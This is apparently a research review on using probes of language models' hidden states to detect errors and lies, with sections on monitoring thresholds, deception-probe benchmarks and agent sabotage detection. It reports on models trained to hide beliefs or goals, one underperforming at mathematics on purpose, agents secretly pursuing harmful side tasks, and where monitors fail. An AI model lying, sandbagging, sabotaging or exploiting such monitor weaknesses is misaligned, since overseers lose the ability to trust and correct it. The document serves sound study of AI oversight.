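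Whether a model can benefit from a readable signal seems to depend on the task. Yuan and colleagues could not reliably use theirs to improve mathematics solutions. But Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (*Legible Failures*, 2026) gave models prompts that assigned obligations to several parties and asked which obligation belonged to whom. Steering the hidden states towards the answer a probe had decoded raised accuracy in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. This is a reason to start with short factual answers and add long reasoning only after the interventions work there.

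### Controls

| What could mislead the test | Control |
|---|---|
| Surprisal | Match right and wrong answers on the probability the model gave them, and report how well surprisal alone does |
| Length | Use one sentence pattern and key words with the same number of tokens |
| Position | Keep the answer at a similar distance from the start of the conversation and from the request to check it |
| Chat markers | Use the same probe in every format and report all layers |
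| Difficulty | Compare right and wrong answers to the same question |
| Repeated questions | Put every version of a question in the training set or every version in the test set |
| Wording | Train a classifier on the text alone and give it the same transfer test |
| A general change in the hidden states | Test whether a probe for an unrelated property also fails to transfer |

The wording control must be trained on one dataset and tested on another, just as the probe is. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) does this for Marks and Tegmark's truth probes, using a classifier that sees only short sequences of words. When trained on comparisons between numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, the classifier was 49% accurate, while the published probes reached 97%, so wording can't explain that transfer. When trained on plain statements about cities and tested on negated ones, the classifier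 was only 35% accurate, presumably because "not" reverses the truth of the pairings it had learned.

Chat markers can hide a signal in some layers but not in others. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a truth probe trained on raw text had an AUROC of 0.92 on chat-formatted statements at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, but was no better than chance between layers 24 and 30. Researchers who tested only those middle layers might wrongly conclude that the model stops tracking truth in conversation.

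Using the same probe in every format matters because a probe retrained for each format may pick up a different property. Jayabahu tested 14 versions of a prompt on one Llama model. Probes retrained for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one version, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986, although both were perfect on conversations with allies.

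The experiment includes a control for an unrelated property because of a result from G. and Lindsey. They had one model read conversations in which the assistant's replies were either its own or another model's, in the same format. The directions that represented surprise and uncertainty in the hidden states when the replies were its own were nearly perpendicular to those when the replies were the other model's. If a change of source rearranges the hidden states this much, a probe for errors could fail for reasons that have little to do with errors. A probe for something neutral, such as whether the answer names a person or a place, would help show whether this had happened.

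### What researchers have already run

Several studies cover part of the design:

| Study | What it varied | What it left out or changed |
|---|---|---|
| *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* | Own and supplied answers to the same questions | Supplied answers were wrong by design, and their label differed from the main experiment |
| G. and Lindsey | Source and role | Truth |
| Tsui | The role of the same inserted error | An informative comparison for own errors |
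| Khullar and colleagues | Truth, source and role, for code | Hidden states |
| Lee and colleagues | Supplied and own answers to one benchmark | Role, and matching for plausibility |
| Tan and colleagues | Self-consistent and varying errors | Role and edits |

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* comes closest to this experiment on error detection. Its probes transferred from the model's own answers to supplied ones, but they predicted the model's verdict on an answer rather than whether the answer was true. The study also supplied no correct answers, so it couldn't test whether Gemma would accept a correct answer that it would not have written itself.

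G. and Lindsey provide the clearest test of source and role together. Llama-3.1-70B read its own and four other models' answers to 20 prompts. The answers appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, or with no chat format. The model's next-token predictions were more certain when the text was its own, and more certain still when that text was in the assistant's turn. The version without chat training showed neither effect clearly. Models with about 2 billion parameters also showed almost no increase in certainty on their own text.

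The experiment would be better run on a large model, because a small one might show no effect of source simply because of its size. Running it on the same model at different stages of training would also help. In one 32-billion-parameter model, training on example conversations made the model more certain about its own text only in the assistant's turn. Further training on preferences between answers extended the effect to the other formats. If the model's leniency towards its own errors developed in the same way, that would be evidence that the leniency and the added certainty have a common origin.

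### Where the comparison with the ERN and Pe stops

The brain studies suggest useful manipulations, but their time scales don't correspond to those of a language model. The ERN and the Pe occur at measurable times after a key press, whereas the order of a model's layers and tokens doesn't measure elapsed time.

When a model generates text, it runs each token through every layer before starting on the next token. When it reads supplied text, it can process many tokens together, one layer at a time. Layer 30 at the answer therefore finishes before layer 15 at the following line break during generation, but after it during reading. The hidden states are the same in both cases, and so is which states can influence which others, so it makes no sense to call one signal "early" and the other "late" based on when they are computed.

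The ERN and the Pe are also averages of voltages over the scalp, while a probe reads the model's hidden state directly. A double dissociation in a model would show that it has two separable processes, but not that they correspond to these two brain waves.

In *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a fast and a slow monitor to AI systems that search for information. The fast monitor checks whether the model's uncertainty fits the variety of the documents it has found. When the two don't fit, the slow monitor compares the situation with past successes and failures and suggests a correction. The monitors improved the systems' results, but the researchers built both of them, so this isn't evidence that language models develop a similar pair on their own.

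A signal after the answer also wouldn't be evidence of consciousness. Researchers connect the Pe with awareness because it varies with whether people report noticing their errors, though that connection has exceptions. In a model, any signal that responds to the answer has to appear at or after it. The model's verdict isn't independent evidence of awareness either, since the signal may just help produce the word "N".

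## What does the difference mean for monitoring AI systems?

Monitoring is harder than the experiment in the previous section because nobody has marked the errors in advance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among what monitoring should detect. To detect these from internal signals, a monitor typically applies a probe to the model's hidden states, scores each output or each step of a longer task, and raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold.

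One reason to read hidden states is that a model's text may reveal less of its reasoning in future, and a monitor that reads only text can't check reasoning that isn't written down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### How often is an alarm right?

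Suppose a detector catches 90% of errors and also flags 10% of correct outputs. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, the share of alarms that are right is:

$$\frac{0.9\,e}{0.9\,e + 0.1\,(1 - e)}$$

The table shows what this means for 10,000 outputs.

| | 1% of outputs wrong | 20% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 90 | 1,800 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 990 | 800 |
| Total alarms | 1,080 | 2,600 |
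| Share of alarms that are right | 8% | 69% |
| Errors missed | 10 | 200 |

The detector is equally good in both columns, with the same AUROC and d′. But when errors are rare, most of its alarms are false because it checks many more correct outputs than errors.

Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If each alarm stops the model, the detector interrupts 11 correct outputs for every error it catches. If an alarm only sends the output to a reviewer, the reviewer finds 90% of the errors by checking 11% of the outputs, which may be worthwhile.

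Published results often come from questions that models find difficult, so they resemble the right-hand column. About 80% of the trivia answers that Bao and colleagues' probe flagged were wrong, but almost 45% of all the answers were wrong. If the probe had the same detection rates but only 1% of all answers were wrong, about 5% of the answers it flagged would be wrong.

False alarms also add up over long tasks. If a monitor flags 1% of harmless steps, and these alarms are independent, an agent that takes 50 harmless steps has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one.

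Testing on supplied falsehoods or inserted errors can overstate the catch rate, because such errors are often less plausible than the model's own and often concern questions the model can answer. Suppose the 90% came from such a test and the detector catches only half of the model's own errors. With 1% of outputs wrong, it would miss 50 errors instead of 10. But total alarms would fall only from 1,080 to 1,040, so someone watching the alarm rate would probably not notice the problem.

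### Why a lie detector can miss a mistake

A lie detector can look for a contrast between what a model states and what it represents as true. A false belief involves no such contrast, so ideal detectors of errors and of lies would give different results:

| What the model believes | What it says | Error detector | Lie detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital | Canberra | No alarm | No alarm |
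| Canberra is the capital | Sydney | Alarm | Alarm |
| Sydney is the capital | Sydney | Alarm | No alarm |
| Sydney is the capital | Canberra | No alarm | Alarm |

In the last row, the model tries to mislead but tells the truth by accident. Slips complicate the second row, because Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model knows it is lying in that context. A model that has learned "Canberra" but fails to use that knowledge hasn't lied, so an ideal lie detector would ignore the slip.

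The usual way of training deception probes doesn't teach them to find mistakes either. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a Gemma model reads an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed in both cases by the opening of the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the". Since the statement's words are identical, the probe has to learn what the instruction changes. An honest mistake involves no such instruction, so the probe may not flag it.

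Tests of lie detectors can also count mistakes as lies. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), Cooney and colleagues say that earlier benchmarks often confused a lack of knowledge with deception. They checked part of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. In this part, a model counts as lying if it answers a question correctly in harmless contexts but wrongly when the question is framed as dangerous. The results of an automated check of Llama 3.3 70B's answers did not match 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. They also estimate that about a third of the underlying questions may have a wrong or ambiguous answer key, and a wrong key can cause a correct answer to be counted as a lie.

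### Lies on instruction and lies from training

The best-known deception probe comes from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, who reported in 2025 that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest replies. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the published code. The code set the alarm threshold using individual token scores pooled across all replies, instead of each reply's average score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies in a role-playing test.

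In most of these tests, a prompt encourages the model to lie. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hide a belief, and looked for evidence that the models held it. One model learned that its user was female. It used feminine word forms in a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, but when the user asked about their gender, it replied that it had no information.

The table compares detectors on prompted lies and on these trained ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

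| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using yes/no probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The first probe still ranked a trained lie above an honest reply 75% of the time, but its alarms were almost useless because its threshold didn't suit the new conversations. The team had set the threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. A monitor needs a threshold that works on new data before anyone has labelled it.

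Another language model did better by reading the written reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only lies where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favoured a detector that could read the reasoning.

Cooney and colleagues report that Liars' Bench also found near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings, both for probes and for classifiers based on unrelated questions. *Beyond Liars' Bench* notes that those detectors had particular trouble when the conversation alone didn't reveal the lie.

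### Lies that nobody asked for

An overseer is most interested in lies that a model tells without being instructed to. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested a probe on such lies from two Llama models. They had trained it on pairs of truthful and deceptive replies from other sources. The probe's AUROC for telling apart a truthful and a deceptive reply to the same request was between 0.90 and 1.00 when the models were instructed to lie, but near chance for unprompted lies. It flagged 9% of the unprompted lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model.

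Some of the labels behind this apparently severe failure are doubtful. In one example, a hotel chain's logistics system had delivered only 60% of the food it had promised to a refugee shelter. In the reply labelled deceptive, the model said the system was meeting 82% of its commitments, then admitted that the last shipment was 40% short. The probe gave this reply a 16% probability of being a lie, and the truthful one 20%. In another example, the model disclosed that explosives had passed through a checkpoint undetected in both the "deceptive" and the "truthful" reply. If many of the unprompted lies were this ambiguous, even a good detector would have done badly.

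A newer study, *Telling FIBS* (2026), is much more encouraging. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model should have known was false. Some probes combined information from several layers and many tokens. Almost all the training text came from other models, but the tests used the monitored models' own behaviour. To score an answer, the team added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

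One test used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. The prompts didn't tell the models to lie, though training had presumably encouraged them to. All the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. The test left out answers that a judge model rated as neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive, which made the task easier. It also pooled answers to different questions, so the probes may have scored higher partly by detecting topics on which a model usually gives false answers.

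The team also tested eight models that had learned to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probes' AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. But the probes had little advantage over a simpler method, which used the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it had been truthful. The median AUROC was 0.913 for that method and 0.908 for the probes.

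One of these models promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. When the user appeared to be a free user, the model gave the same denial, but the probe flagged it only 2% of the time. The researchers suggest that in this role, the model may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. If a lie detector finds no lies, that result may apply only to the role the model is playing during the test.

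No study has run the old and new detectors on the same unprompted lies, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from better probes. The choice of model probably matters too, because a lie detector has less information to use when a model represents its own behaviour poorly. Cooney and colleagues found that an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B answered 17.5% to 20% of their questions by confessing to behaviours it hadn't learned, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

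### Watching an agent at work

*Telling FIBS* also tested probes on agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks. Some agents were told to secretly complete a harmful side task. After each step, the team added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and the answer "No", then used the probes to score the result. In two simulated environments, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions.

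The gap was larger at a stricter setting, with false alarms on 1% of harmless steps. Of the steps after the sabotage began, the best probe for one large Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more than a monitor based on another company's model. However, the team chose the thresholds using the test data, which a real overseer couldn't do. In the environment with longer tasks, they also had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" to keep false alarms down, and an overseer doesn't always know what to ask about.

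These are good results for catching sabotage, but they provide little evidence about honest mistakes. If an agent deletes the wrong folder and its hidden states represent the job as done correctly, "No" is an honest answer to the question about unrequested actions. The researchers note that their probes can be no more accurate than the model's own beliefs.

### How developers use these tools now

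Some newer tools translate hidden states into text instead of giving a score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another copy to rebuild the hidden state from the description. A more accurate reconstruction means the description carried more information. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers checked important findings with other methods.

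Anthropic used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model apparently treated a situation as a test without saying so. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detection. The weaker hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among several, which requires only a moderate signal. The stronger hope is that a detector will support claims such as "there is a 95% probability that this model doesn't believe it has a certain goal". They consider the stronger hope far out of reach for current methods.

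A detector can also help decide which outputs should get expensive review. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues tested this on the data used to train models, sending flagged replies to a more reliable evaluator. It worked well when the detector was trained on similar conversations. But one detector, which read the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter model and was trained on a different dataset, had to flag roughly half of the truthful replies to catch 99% of the lies. If 1% of all replies were lies, only about 2% of the flagged replies would be lies.

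### Choosing and testing a monitor

A developer should test a monitor only on graded outputs from the model's normal work, although the training data can come from elsewhere, as the results in *Telling FIBS* suggest. The developer also has to set the threshold before looking at the test results.

Measuring a monitor's catch rate takes a lot of grading when errors are rare. If 1% of outputs are wrong, finding 100 errors means grading about 10,000 outputs, and even then a catch rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Grading only the flagged outputs would take less work, but it would leave out the errors the monitor missed. One compromise is to measure false alarms on ordinary work and the catch rate on harder tasks, where errors are more common. The errors on harder tasks may be of a different kind, though, so graders still need to check some ordinary outputs that raised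 no alarm.

The results should list self-consistent errors separately, because an average can hide how often the monitor misses them. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of errors that vary between samples and 40% of self-consistent errors, which the model repeats every time. If a model makes 70 errors that vary and 30 self-consistent ones, the monitor catches 75% overall. Tan and colleagues found that larger models make far fewer errors that vary but about as many self-consistent errors. If a new model makes 20 errors that vary and 30 self-consistent ones, the same monitor catches only 60% overall, though its detection rate for each kind hasn't changed.

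Any monitor that reads hidden states should also be compared with methods that don't need them, including token probabilities, agreement between repeated samples, the model's own report and a second model that reads the text. If a simpler method does as well, reading the hidden states may not be worth the effort. A small gain can still be valuable if the two methods miss different errors.

When the model's belief itself may be wrong, its output has to be checked against something outside the model, such as tests for a program or a source for a factual claim. A second model can help, but it can share the first model's misconception, and a new conversation with the same model doesn't supply the missing knowledge. A monitor that reads hidden states can help decide which outputs to check first, as long as some of the outputs it doesn't flag also get an outside check.
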